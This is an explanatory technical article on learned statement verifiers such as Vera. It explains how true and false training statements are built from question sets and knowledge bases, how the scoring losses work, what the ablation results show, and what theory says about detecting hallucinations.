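# Learned verifiers that score whether a statement is true or plausible

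## What a statement verifier does and how it is scored

A statement verifier is a model that rates the correctness of a declarative statement on a scale from 0 (incorrect) to 1 (correct). This rating is usually called a plausibility score. Developers use verifiers to catch errors in a language model's output, clean up machine-generated collections of facts, and choose between candidate answers.

The best documented verifier is Vera, built on the language model T5. In *Vera*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it on a claim reportedly made by an early version of ChatGPT, that a marble would sink to the bottom of a bowl of mercury because it is much less dense than mercury. Vera scored the claim 0.04, then 0.96 after they corrected it to say that the marble would float. The two versions share their premise and many of their words, so a model that reacted only to topic or vocabulary would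 give them about the same score. *Counterfactual Samples Constructing for Commonsense Statements Estimation* (2024) generalizes this into a requirement that the predicted label should reverse whenever changing one critical word (such as "swim" to "run") reverses a statement's plausibility.

### The task and its limits

Vera's network condenses the statement into a vector, and a final layer turns the vector into one unbounded number, the logit z. The sigmoid function, s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit into a score s between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, which Liu and colleagues use as the dividing line between correct and incorrect. The two marble scores correspond to logits of about −3.2 and +3.2. *Model Card for Vera* describes a score between the extremes as the model's confidence that the statement is correct. This interpretation is valid only if scores match frequencies,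 so that about 80% of statements scored near 0.8 are true.

Liu and colleagues set five conditions on the input:

1. It is in natural language. "Bicycles are used for transportation" qualifies; the database entry (bicycle, UsedFor, transportation) does not.
2. It is declarative. "An average dog can follow an instruction manual" qualifies, and the same words as a question do not. The input may run to several sentences, in which case one score covers the whole.
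3. It is self-contained. "The man is sleeping" fails, because nobody can judge it without knowing which man.
4. It is objectively correct or incorrect.
5. Widely held commonsense knowledge is in principle enough to decide it. "Ljubljana is the capital of Slovenia" fails.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth condition is a simplification. Extra context can overturn a commonsense statement, but they assume one unambiguous label, as most of the available datasets do. For example, "Birds can fly" is generally true, but penguins can't fly. *I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), which trained an earlier verifier on sentences of this sort, counted a statement as valid if it was generally true, even if it had exceptions. *The Plausibility Machine Commonsense PMC Dataset* goes further and treats plausibility as subjective, which calls for graded labels from several people.

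A yes-or-no label suits some statements better than others. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write sets of sentences that differ only in who performs an action. In one set, someone catches a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field. A goalie is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible. Eight people rated 120 such sentences and disagreed most near the boundary between plausible and implausible. A yes-or-no label therefore loses little for the goalie, but another annotator might well reverse the label for the hockey player.

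The fifth condition excludes encyclopaedic facts because Vera has no retrieval component and relies entirely on what training has stored in its parameters. One lookup would settle what the capital of Slovenia is, but if the model never stored the answer, it cannot work it out from general knowledge. Probably no document discusses that marble in that bowl, yet anyone who knows how density works can reach the answer. Liu and colleagues wanted a tool for claims like this, where direct evidence is hard to retrieve and the answer depends on some implicit, fuzzy reasoning. The exclusion is not strict in practice, since one of their own test sets, CREAK, mixes commonsense with knowledge about named entities, and a user can still enter the sentence about Ljubljana and get a score.

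### Plausible, true, supported

The claim that a certain company was founded in 1850 is plausible in Baghel and colleagues' sense, because it fits ordinary knowledge of the world. Whether it is true depends on when the company was founded, while whether it is supported depends on the document used to check it. A document that gives the founding year as 1920 refutes the claim, and one that never mentions the company neither supports nor refutes it. *LLMpedia* (2026) therefore requires its automated fact-checker to return "insufficient" whenever the evidence does not address the claim. Without this rule, a naive judge would treat missing evidence as refutation and overcount false claims. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) requires a passage to establish the whole claim before the verdict can be "supported", and does not count a merely relevant passage as evidence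 of truth. Even a fully supported claim may be false, since documents contain mistakes.

A fourth notion, likelihood as text, is easy to confuse with plausibility. Researchers sometimes use the probability a language model assigns to a sentence as a rough plausibility score, but people write about what is typical, not everything that is possible. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a dentist breathing helium. This is possible, but almost nobody writes about it, so a model that relies on word statistics has trouble accepting it. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) also keeps a dataset of likely and unlikely text separate from its datasets of true and false statements.

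Vera's output is called "plausibility", but its training labels are "correct" and "incorrect". Plausibility and correctness are assumed to coincide for statements that meet the five conditions. The claim about the founding date can be plausible but incorrect, so a high score for it is at best a sign that it sounds reasonable.

### Four kinds of checker

Vera is a pretrained language model fine-tuned on labelled statements to score statements. When scoring, it takes only the statement as input.

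An evidence-based verifier takes a statement and a document and judges whether the document supports the statement. *VerifAI* (2026) fine-tunes small models to check a biomedical claim against the abstract cited for it. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses three general language models for the same task, giving them five retrieved sentences per claim and instructing them not to use outside knowledge.

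Another option is to ask a general language model whether the statement is correct, without special training or evidence. Liu and colleagues did this for comparison, using a prompt that asked for a yes or no answer based on commonsense knowledge. If the model's logits are available, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" can replace Vera's z. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not provide logits at the time, so Liu and colleagues scored their answers as 1 or 0 and added a little random noise to break ties. They acknowledge that this may understate how good those models were.

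A truth probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) take the activations at the statement's last token, subtract the training-set average to get a vector h, and fit a weight vector w so that the sigmoid of w·h gives the probability that the statement is true. Vera's last step uses nearly the same arithmetic, but fine-tuning Vera also changes the underlying network. Training a probe leaves the network unchanged, so the probe has to rely on a distinction the network already encodes.

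*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) uses checkers that read only the claim as a control, to measure how well the label can be predicted from the claim alone. If such a checker does well, the wording of the claims may reveal their labels. Vera always reads only the claim, which makes it harder to tell whether a good result comes from knowledge of the world or from patterns of phrasing in the data.

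### From critics to a general scorer

Vera's direct forerunners were critics, small classifiers that each filtered the output of just one text generator. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used the language model GPT-3 to write about 6.5 million short inferences, such as that someone who starts running gets in shape. Human annotators judged 10,000 of them. To make a critic, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 8,000 of these judgements and kept the rest for development and testing.

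They also checked what the critic had learned. Random guessing scored 79.3 on average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts good items above bad ones. A critic that read only the event ("X starts running") scored 86.2, one that read only the consequence scored 81.9, and one that read both scored 94.0. So the critic succeeded partly by spotting clumsy phrasing, which shows in either half. The rest of the task required considering both halves together, as with the generated inference that because X cannot find his shirt, X is wearing a shirt.

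Bhagavatula and colleagues trained their critic in the same way, from the same base model, on about 12,000 labelled statements generated by the smaller GPT-2 XL. In the same year, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, built a verifier into a question-answering system. One model with 11 billion parameters generates premises for a candidate answer and also scores, from 0 to 1, whether it "believes" each premise, which they define as answering yes to the question "Is X true?". To get false premises for training, they had an early version generate arguments for wrong answers. One argument was that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. Crowdworkers marked which premises were true, adding 7,013 labelled premises to the training data.

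In *UnifiedQA-v2*, Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi (2022) trained a general question-answering model on 20 datasets, some of them made of yes/no questions. Liu and colleagues later repurposed it as a verifier by comparing its logits for "yes" and "no" on a bare statement.

The critics generalized poorly. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark with five choices per question, Liu and colleagues found that the symbolic knowledge distillation critic ranked the correct statement first 20% of the time, the same as chance. To address this, they trained Vera on about 7 million statements from 19 question-answering datasets and two knowledge bases, including the human-labelled statements from both critic projects. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) applied Vera without modification to the explanations that vision-language models give for their answers, and in August 2026 Baghel and colleagues still named it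 as their example of a dedicated plausibility estimator.

### Ranking and thresholds

Many test sets for verifiers consist of statement groups. A group holds all the statements made from one question or one knowledge-base entry, and at most one of them is correct. The group below comes from a question that Tafjord and colleagues use about what a magnet will stick to. The scores are invented for illustration.

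| Statement | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A magnet will stick to a belt buckle. | correct | 0.78 |
| A magnet will stick to a wooden table. | incorrect | 0.56 |
| A magnet will stick to a plastic cup. | incorrect | 0.22 |
| A magnet will stick to a paper plate. | incorrect | 0.09 |

Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of groups in which the correct statement gets the highest score, and this group counts as correct. Per-statement accuracy is the share of individual statements that fall on the correct side of a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it is three out of four here, because the incorrect statement about the wooden table scores above 0.5. Only the ranking matters when picking an answer to a question. But a sentence in a chatbot's reply has no alternatives to rank against, and a verifier with these scores would accept the statement about the wooden table.

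A useless verifier that rejected every statement would score 75% on per-statement accuracy in four-choice groups, because three in every four statements are false. Liu and colleagues therefore use this measure only on test sets with roughly equal numbers of true and false statements.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose we add a second group, with a score of 0.45 for its true statement and 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for its false ones. Multiple-choice accuracy is still two out of two. But the two true statements and six false ones form twelve pairs, and in one of them the false wooden table statement (0.56) scores above the second group's true statement (0.45). AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92.

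Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the verifier scores almost all false statements higher than true ones. Poulis and colleagues found this when they trained probes on plain statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In some early layers of the model, AUROC fell to about 0 because the probes separated true from false almost perfectly but with the labels reversed.

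Precision and recall describe a filter's results at a chosen threshold. When a filter is meant to keep true statements, precision is the share of kept statements that are true, and recall is the share of true statements that are kept. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. Human judges accepted 78.5% of the unfiltered inferences that West and colleagues collected. A lenient cutoff on the critic's score reduced the set from 6.5 million inferences to 5.1 million and raised precision, the accepted share, to 88.4%. The strictest cutoff left 2.5 million, with a precision of 96.4%. These figures imply that recall was nearly nine in ten for the lenient filter and a little under half for the strictest. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number by averaging precision over the range of recall.

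When the aim is to catch errors, precision and recall refer to the false statements instead of the true ones. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 91% and a recall of 74% on 54 statements, made up of 27 mistakes by ChatGPT and their corrected versions. These figures correspond to 20 of the 27 mistakes caught and 2 correct statements wrongly flagged.

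## Making true and false statements from question sets and knowledge bases

Ordinary text rarely comes with labels showing which sentences are true. In question-answering datasets, however, people have already marked the right answers, and in knowledge bases (organized collections of facts), they have gathered true entries. Liu and colleagues used almost entirely automatic methods to convert both kinds of source into labelled statements for Vera. Correct statements take little extra work to produce this way. Incorrect ones are harder to make because each should be reliably false, but not so absurd that a model can reject it without using any factual knowledge.

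### From questions to statement groups

The conversion rule depends on the form of the question. In the table below, the cannon and dog examples come from Vera's data and the other three are invented for illustration.

| Source item | Rule | Resulting statement |
|---|---|---|
| A question with choices: "What would someone wear to protect themselves from a cannon?" | A conversion model merges the question with the choice | One would wear body armor to protect themselves from a cannon. |
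| A sentence with a blank: "A bicycle has ___ wheels." | The choice fills the blank | A bicycle has two wheels. |
| An unfinished sentence: "To dry wet boots overnight," | The choice follows the sentence | To dry wet boots overnight, stuff them with newspaper. |
| Choices without a question | The choice stands alone | She poured the milk into a glass. |
| A yes/no question: "Can an average dog follow an instruction manual?" | The statement asserts the answer "yes" | An average dog can follow an instruction manual. |

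In 2021, Jifan Chen, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett developed the conversion model in the first row to check the answers of question-answering systems. Liu and colleagues turn every yes/no question into a statement that asserts "yes" and keep the original answer as the label. The dog statement is therefore labeled incorrect, and the conversion never adds a negation.

The cannon question has five choices, so it yields a statement group of five:

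| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| One would wear an ungulate to protect themselves from a cannon. | incorrect |
| One would wear a bomber to protect themselves from a cannon. | incorrect |
| One would wear body armor to protect themselves from a cannon. | correct |
| One would wear a tank to protect themselves from a cannon. | incorrect |
| One would wear a hat to protect themselves from a cannon. | incorrect |

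A multiple-choice question gives a group of statements with exactly one correct, while a yes/no question gives a group of one, which may be correct or incorrect. Liu and colleagues handled some datasets differently. Com2Sense, for example, consists of complementary pairs of true and false statements, and they grouped each pair as if the two statements were choices for the same question.

Converting a multiple-choice question into separate statements changes what the labels mean. The question's author only has to make sure that one choice is better than the others, but after conversion each of the other choices becomes a statement labelled incorrect. This does little harm to the cannon question. For a question about how somebody would feel, though, the second-best answer may be reasonable on its own.

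To measure how changing the format affects performance, Liu and colleagues trained a second T5 model to answer the same multiple-choice questions in their original form. It beat Vera by 1.5 percentage points on the seen multiple-choice benchmarks. They hypothesize that a question-answering model does better because it can compare all the choices, while a verifier scores each one separately. A verifier also has to run once per choice, but it can score a sentence that never had any alternatives.

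### Knowledge-base entries and the size of the collection

GenericsKB, one of the two knowledge bases, contains general statements that are already in sentence form. One entry is "Rubber stamps provide a way to make messages stand out." Liu and colleagues keep it as a correct statement, then replace its subject with three others drawn at random from the knowledge base, in this case Arabic numbers, bandages and meat tenderizers. They label the three new statements incorrect.

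Material that is not in sentence form needs templates to turn it into statements. One example is the set of human-judged inferences from the symbolic knowledge distillation project, which Liu and colleagues count among their 19 question-answering sets. Each inference links two events by a relation. In one, PersonX doesn't like to wait, and the intent is "to get the job done". The template turns this into "Arnold doesn't like to wait. Because Arnold wanted to get the job done." The wording is clumsy, but it does not reveal the label because true and false inferences go through the same templates.

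Atomic2020 supplies 803,541 groups and GenericsKB supplies 775,820. Each group has four statements, so the two knowledge bases together supply about 1.6 million groups and 6 million statements. The 19 question sets supply about 200,000 groups and, by Liu and colleagues' count, 400,000 statements, though multiplying each set's questions by its number of choices gives about 520,000. Random swaps account for about 4.7 million statements, roughly seven in ten of the whole collection.

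The question sets also vary widely in size. Winogrande has 40,398 training questions and Social IQA has 33,410, together making up 38% of the question-set groups. Each of the two AI2 Science sets has just over 600. Most statements are short, with median lengths ranging from 10 tokens in ComVE to 39 in QuaRel, so Vera was trained on few long or heavily qualified claims.

### Where the falsehoods come from

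Most of the question sets were built by hand or taken from school exams, so people wrote most of the wrong choices. These vary in difficulty even within one question. When a question asks what someone would wear for protection from cannon fire, "ungulate" is absurd, whereas "tank" is wrong only because nobody wears one. Wrong choices that happen to be true should be fairly rare, since somebody chose the right answer with the alternatives in view, but the best-answer problem will produce some. Liu and colleagues worried more that a model could learn the human authors' habits of wording instead of the facts.

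To dilute those habits, Liu and colleagues used a small language model to write more wrong answers for nine of the question sets. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and kept the three least probable, as long as each had a probability below 0.15. They chose this cutoff by inspecting a small sample, in which answers above it were more often plausible. The nine sets have about 72,500 training questions, so the method could add at most about 218,000 false statements. The verifier can't have been trained on all of these at once, because they capped each group at four statements during training, and a four-choice question with three extra answers has seven.

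A low probability is only an indirect sign that an answer is wrong. The small model may give a correct answer a low probability because the wording is unusual or, unless the calculation corrects for length, because the answer is long. An answer of five tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a total probability of 0.08 and falls below the cutoff. Keeping only the least probable answers reduces the risk of including a correct one, but it also favours the strangest answers, which are probably the easiest to reject. Even so, these falsehoods improved Vera's accuracy on benchmarks it had not trained on.

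Random subject swaps take the least effort but are the crudest method. Liu and colleagues describe the results as relatively easy to identify and concede that some may be true. In their own example, Arabic numbers arguably do make some messages stand out. A swap is more likely to produce a true statement when many subjects fit the rest of the sentence. Many things "can be found in a house", for example, while few things besides rubber stamps are made for stamping.

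Suppose that 5% of the subjects in the knowledge base would make a typical sentence true. About 14% of groups would then contain at least one mislabelled statement (1 − 0.95³), and the whole collection would contain about 237,000 mislabelled statements. The 5% is illustrative, because Liu and colleagues report no error rate for any of their methods. Having several people relabel a sample of the "incorrect" statements would provide an estimate. Liu and colleagues limited the effect of mislabelling by training on the knowledge-base statements first and the cleaner question-set statements afterwards.

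The collection also includes about 34,000 machine-generated statements that people had judged for the two earlier critic projects, symbolic knowledge distillation and I2D2. The false ones are mistakes that language models made, so they resemble the errors a verifier has to detect in use. In the development portions, 212 of 1,015 statements from symbolic knowledge distillation are false, as are 6,936 of 13,094 from I2D2. A true statement is labeled false only if an annotator makes a mistake, but a person has to label every statement, so this source is much smaller than the swaps.

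### Why correct statements alone are not enough

A model trained only on correct statements could fit its training data perfectly by giving every input a score of 1. False examples make this strategy fail. Telling correct statements from incorrect ones also matters for models that generate text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations originate as errors in this kind of binary classification.

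Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, worked out when any method can learn what true statements have in common and reject everything else. They assume a countable set of possible statements and a countable collection of "languages". Each language represents one way the world might be and contains the statements that are true in that world.

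An adversary secretly picks one language, K, as the truth. It also picks a set G, which represents everything the language model under test can output. The adversary then lists the members of K one by one, in any order and with repeats, so that every member eventually appears. After each item, the detector can check whether finitely many statements of its choice belong to G. It then has to judge whether G ⊆ K, meaning that the model outputs only true statements. The detector succeeds in the limit if all its judgements are correct from some finite step onward.

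Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for a collection if and only if the collection is identifiable in the limit, a notion that E. Mark Gold introduced in the 1960s. A learner identifies K in the limit if, given the same kind of list, it makes only finitely many wrong guesses before settling on K.

The proof converts each kind of algorithm into the other. Given an identifier, the detector takes the identifier's current guess for K and searches a growing list of statements for one that is in G but not in the guess. Once the guess has settled on K, this search raises no false alarms and eventually finds any real error.

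In the other direction, the identifier goes through a growing list of candidate languages and discards any that lacks a statement it has already seen. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate, treating the candidate as the model's output, and names the first one the detector passes. A candidate that lacks part of K is eventually discarded. A candidate that contains all of K plus other statements is always consistent with the examples, but the detector eventually flags it as a hallucination.

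Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the task with whole numbers. The statements are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the language Lᵢ contains the multiples of i. Suppose K is L₂, the even numbers. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, but one that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because 3 and 9 are odd.

A detector can track the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. If the list starts with 12, 8, 6, the divisor goes from 12 to 4 to 2 and stays there. Suppose the detector checks the first dozen numbers, and later more, and flags a model if it outputs any of them that the divisor does not divide. After the first item, it wrongly flags the multiples-of-4 model, because 4 is not a multiple of 12. From the second item onward it passes that model, and it flags the multiples-of-3 model throughout.

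The same method works for every Lᵢ, because i must appear in the list at some point, and the divisor then equals i. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly remark that no detector exists for this collection, but the error does not affect their theorem.

No detector works for the collection made up of the set of all positive integers and the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on. Suppose the model outputs every positive integer. The adversary lists 1 repeatedly until the detector reports a hallucination, which it must eventually do because K could be {1}. The adversary then lists 2 until the detector reports a hallucination again, which it must do because K could be {1, 2}, and continues with 3, 4 and so on. The full list contains every positive integer, so K is the set of all positive integers and the model never hallucinated, yet the detector raised infinitely many false alarms.

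Dana Angluin found the general condition in 1980, and *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates it. A collection is identifiable from true examples exactly when every language in it has a "tell-tale", a finite set of members that is not contained in any other language in the collection that is a proper subset of the first. For the multiples of i, the number i is enough. The set of all positive integers has no tell-tale in the second collection, because any finite set of positive integers fits inside some {1, …, n}.

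Providing false statements labelled as false removes the obstacle. The adversary must list every possible statement, true or false, with its label. The detector reports a hallucination once it finds a statement labelled false in G, the set of statements the model can produce. If the model makes errors, one of them eventually appears in the list, and if it makes none, the detector never reports a hallucination. This works for every countable collection.

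### What the theorems leave out

Karbasi and colleagues see these results as theoretical support for training on expert-labelled mistakes. That support is weaker for a verifier like Vera, which has to judge statements whose labels it has not seen for almost every input. Their successful detector never has to do this, because it looks statements up in an ever-growing answer key.

The impossibility result also concerns a model's entire, possibly infinite, output. For one known statement, true examples are enough in the limit, because a verifier can answer "false" until the statement appears in the list of examples and "true" from then on. This is useless in practice because there is no limit on how long the statement could take to appear. A simpler reason for including false examples is more relevant to Vera. Without them, nothing in training pushes the scorer to give low scores.

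The setting also assumes unlimited data and computation, correct labels, and statements that are each clearly true or false. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications strengthen the negative result, since a task that is impossible with unlimited clean data will not get easier with less. The same simplifications weaken the positive result. They leave open how many false examples a detector needs, how much computation the task takes, and whether detection still works with noisy labels. Their own labelled detector can fail after one labelling error, because if a true statement is labelled "false" and the model produces it, the detector reports a hallucination forever.

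Researchers know more about noise in the related problem of identification. Li and colleagues consider a world where every statement except s is true. If the adversary's list of true statements may contain one mistake, the adversary can list every statement, including s, and the learner cannot tell which one is false.

Pairs with exactly one true member are more robust here, even without labels showing which member is true. Every valid pair contains s, so the learner can find s by counting how many pairs lack each statement, despite any finite number of bad pairs. Vera's two-choice groups have this structure and are also labeled. The labels still matter, because reversing every truth value in a world leaves its valid pairs unchanged.

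This robustness ends when the number of bad pairs can grow without limit, however slowly, because an adversary can then make any two candidate worlds indistinguishable. Random subject swaps would also produce unlimited errors in an endless stream, but random errors do less harm than errors an adversary chooses. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) describes earlier work on intermediate cases, including Jain's 1994 extension of Gold's model, which allows infinitely many errors but limits how densely they occur.

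### Making falsehoods harder

Recent projects use much stronger language models to write falsehoods, and control the type of error more closely. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) built training data for an evidence-based verifier by planting errors of a chosen type in claims that a document supports. They first linked each sentence of a claim to the passages that support it. A language model then received an error type, analysed the original sentence, inserted the error and explained the change.

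Their nine strategies include swapping entities, reversing cause and effect, and merging two sentences so that both actions are attributed to one subject. Some changes are subtle, such as turning "The company forecast growth" into "The company grew", or shortening "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". Shortening a phrase may not change its meaning, so a language model checks in two stages that the result is a distortion and not a paraphrase.

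Each supported claim yields nine false versions and stays in the data as a tenth, error-free sample. This gives 15,660 training samples in total. Expert annotators checked 100 samples and agreed with 95% of the planted errors, although a sample of that size leaves the true rate uncertain by several percentage points. Vera's swapped statements lack this kind of check.

Not all of the labels would be valid for a verifier that works without documents, because one strategy adds details that the document does not mention. These details are unsupported but may well be true.

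Planted errors also follow patterns of their own. Bai and colleagues tested two fine-tuned models on naming the error type in a manually verified test set from the same pipeline. The better model reached a balanced accuracy of 92%, against 49% for GPT-5. On FRANK, an existing benchmark, it led GPT-5 by less than one point (77.2% against 76.5%). Coarser scoring on FRANK may explain part of the smaller lead, but much of the model's advantage on the pipeline's own test set probably comes from training on errors made the same way.

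Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, went further and measured how convincing each falsehood was. They studied code completion, where a model fills a gap in a program, but the method would carry over to statements. They took about 400,000 gaps from public code and used the developer's own line as the correct answer for each. Three frontier models then wrote about 2.5 million plausible but wrong alternatives, such as calls to functions that do not exist.

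Early prompts produced invented names that began with "Fake", "Bogus" or "Hallucinated". A model can learn to avoid such words without learning anything about code, so the researchers told the generators to keep the names plausible.

To measure difficulty, Erfanian and colleagues gave wrong completions to three smaller language models, with no warning that there might be errors. The "fool rate" is the share of these models that labeled a completion correct. They then sorted the examples into easy, medium and hard tiers and separately trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples from each. On Delulu, a benchmark of code hallucinations, the models trained on easy, medium and hard examples reproduced the correct completion exactly in 32.7%, 37.4% and 37.7% of cases, respectively.

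This is modest evidence for selecting by difficulty. The same model scored about 43% before this training, so all three small training sets made it worse, while the full set of about 100,000 examples raised its score to nearly 62%. In earlier runs with about 16,600 examples per tier, models trained on the three tiers scored within a point of each other, which suggests that difficulty matters mainly when data are scarce.

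These models also never trained on the wrong completions, which served only to identify difficult gaps. A verifier would train on them directly, and a high fool rate is then ambiguous, because a statement that every judge accepts may be either a convincing falsehood or true. Since the medium tier gave nearly all of the improvement over the easy one, someone building a verifier could leave out the statements that fool every judge, or have people check them first, and probably lose little.

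## Training the scorer

Liu and colleagues trained the verifier on these statement groups by fine-tuning an existing language model with a new output layer. They kept each group in one training batch because part of the training compares statements within a group.

### From a statement to a logit

Most of Vera is the encoder of T5-v1.1-XXL, a pretrained language model. The encoder has about 5 billion parameters and turns a statement into a list of vectors, one for each token. Vera uses only the vector h for the end-of-sequence token, which comes last. A linear layer computes the logit z = w·h + b, and the sigmoid function converts it into a score. This layer adds only a few thousand parameters, so nearly all the information Vera uses to score a statement must be stored in the encoder. Training updates both the encoder and the linear layer.

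The end marker works in two kinds of network. In T5's encoder, every vector depends on the whole statement, so other positions could also have worked. In a left-to-right model such as LLaMA, each word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it, so only the last position covers the whole statement. Using the end marker in both let Liu and colleagues build a second Vera on LLaMA and compare it with the T5 version.

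The code that Liu and colleagues published with the model cuts the input at 128 tokens, so any text after that has no effect on the score. It uses the vector at the last position, which is correct when scoring one statement at a time. In a batch of statements of different lengths, the shorter ones end in padding, so anyone adapting the code for batches has to find each statement's end marker and use the vector there. Before applying the sigmoid, the code divides the logit by a constant that Liu and colleagues fitted after training to correct overconfidence.

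### Three losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Vera's total loss is a weighted sum of three:

L = 1.0 × L_bin + 1.0 × L_mc + 0.1 × L_ctr

The binary classification loss treats each statement separately. With y = 1 for a correct statement and y = 0 for an incorrect one, it is

L_bin = −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s)

This loss is close to zero when the score s is close to the label, and it grows without limit as s approaches the wrong label. Most groups contain more false statements than true ones, so Liu and colleagues average the loss separately over the true and the false statements in a group and add the two averages. If a model could not distinguish the four statements in a group, a plain average would push every score towards 0.25, the share of true statements. With separate averages, the best constant score is 0.5. This probably helps explain why a logit of 0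 was close to the best threshold for separating correct from incorrect statements.

The multi-class loss treats the group as a multiple-choice question. If z* is the logit of the correct statement and z₁ to z_C are the logits of all C statements in the group, it is

L_mc = −log( e^(z*) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_C)) )

The fraction is the exponential of the correct statement's logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits in its group, an operation known as softmax. The loss falls when the correct statement's logit rises relative to the others. The loss does not apply to yes/no questions because their groups have only one statement.

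The supervised contrastive loss acts on the vectors h and not on the logits. For each statement i in the batch, it is

L_ctr = −log( Σ_same e^(cos(hᵢ, h_k)/τ) / Σ_all e^(cos(hᵢ, h_k)/τ) )

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The upper sum runs over the other statements with the same label as i, and the lower sum runs over all the other statements in the batch. The loss pulls true statements towards one another, whatever their subject, and pushes them away from false ones. The temperature τ is 0.05, which magnifies small differences in similarity. For example, if a statement has a similarity of 0.8 to the only other statement with its label and 0.7 to the only statement with the opposite label, the first exponential term is e² ≈ 7.4 times the second, and the loss is about 0.13.

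Only this loss compares statements from different groups. A full batch holds 64 groups of up to four statements. In a batch of knowledge-base groups, the loss moves each true statement towards the 63 other true statements and away from 192 false ones, three of which share most of its wording.

### Why ranking alone is not enough

Suppose the model gives four statements logits of 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 and −1.5, and only statement A is correct.

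| Statement | Logit | Score | Binary loss | Softmax share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| B (incorrect) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| C (incorrect) | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| D (incorrect) | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The multi-class loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26, which is low because A is well ahead. But B, which is false, scores 0.62 and passes the 0.5 threshold. The binary loss penalizes this. It is 0.13 for the true statement plus an average of 0.50 for the false ones, or about 0.62 in total, and B accounts for more than half of the total.

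The multi-class loss cannot correct this on its own because it depends only on differences between logits. Adding 3 to every logit would make the verifier accept all four statements and raise the binary loss to about 2.46, but the multi-class loss would stay at 0.26. Subtracting 1 from every logit would put all four statements on the correct side of the threshold and lower the binary loss to 0.54, again without changing the multi-class loss.

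The multi-class loss adds pressure on the highest-scoring false statement. A loss pushes a logit down in proportion to its derivative with respect to that logit. For a false statement, the derivative of the multi-class loss is the statement's softmax share, so this loss pushes B down 7.4 times as hard as D. The binary loss pushes B down only 3.4 times as hard as D. Training with both losses therefore concentrates on the mistakes that would change a ranking, while still tying the scores to a fixed threshold.

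### Noisy data first

Liu and colleagues trained in two stages of 50,000 steps each. Stage A used the knowledge-base statements, whose false versions come from random subject swaps. Stage B trained the resulting model further on the question-set statements. At 64 groups per step, 50,000 steps are enough for about two passes through the knowledge-base data and more than sixteen through the question data.

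They found this order better than training on either source alone or on a mixture. In an unweighted mixture, only about one group in nine would come from a question set, and the mislabelled swaps would keep influencing the model until the end of training. With two stages, the model can learn broadly from the noisy data and then adjust to the cleaner labels. However, this repeats the question data many times, giving the model many chances to pick up phrasing habits specific to those datasets.

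### What each part contributed

Liu and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them cumulatively, first the contrastive loss, then stage A, then the false statements written by a small language model.

| Removed | Effect on seen benchmarks | Effect on unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | small | lower accuracy |
| Stage A (knowledge bases) | lower accuracy | lower accuracy |
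| Machine-written falsehoods | slightly higher accuracy | lower accuracy |

They removed either the multi-class or the binary loss from this reduced version. Removing the multi-class loss lowered accuracy mainly on multiple-choice benchmarks, including unseen ones. Removing the binary loss substantially lowered accuracy on yes/no benchmarks. The example above would predict this, because those benchmarks depend on the threshold.

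Overall, the removals hurt performance more on unseen benchmarks than on seen ones. A developer who tested only on held-out questions from the training datasets might therefore have judged the machine-written falsehoods slightly harmful and dropped them. Because the removals were cumulative, they show the effect of removing stage A only for a model already trained without the contrastive loss. The two may partly substitute for each other, so removing stage A alone might do less damage.

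The choice of base model also made a difference. The table gives average accuracy for the two versions of Vera.

| Benchmarks | T5 encoder (5 billion) | LLaMA (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 seen | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| 5 unseen, with tasks similar to the training data | 81.7% | 75.7% |
| 7 unseen, with less similar tasks | 83.4% | 82.6% |

The T5 version was more accurate on 24 of the 29 benchmarks, despite being smaller. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because T5's encoder processes each token using the words after it as well as those before. That explanation is plausible but untested, since the two base models also differ in their pretraining, and the researchers used different learning rates and did not search extensively for the best settings. Nearly nine-tenths of the six-point gap in the middle row comes from PROST and Spatial Commonsense, two tests of physical reasoning. On the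 other three benchmarks in that row, T5 leads by an average of 1.2 points.

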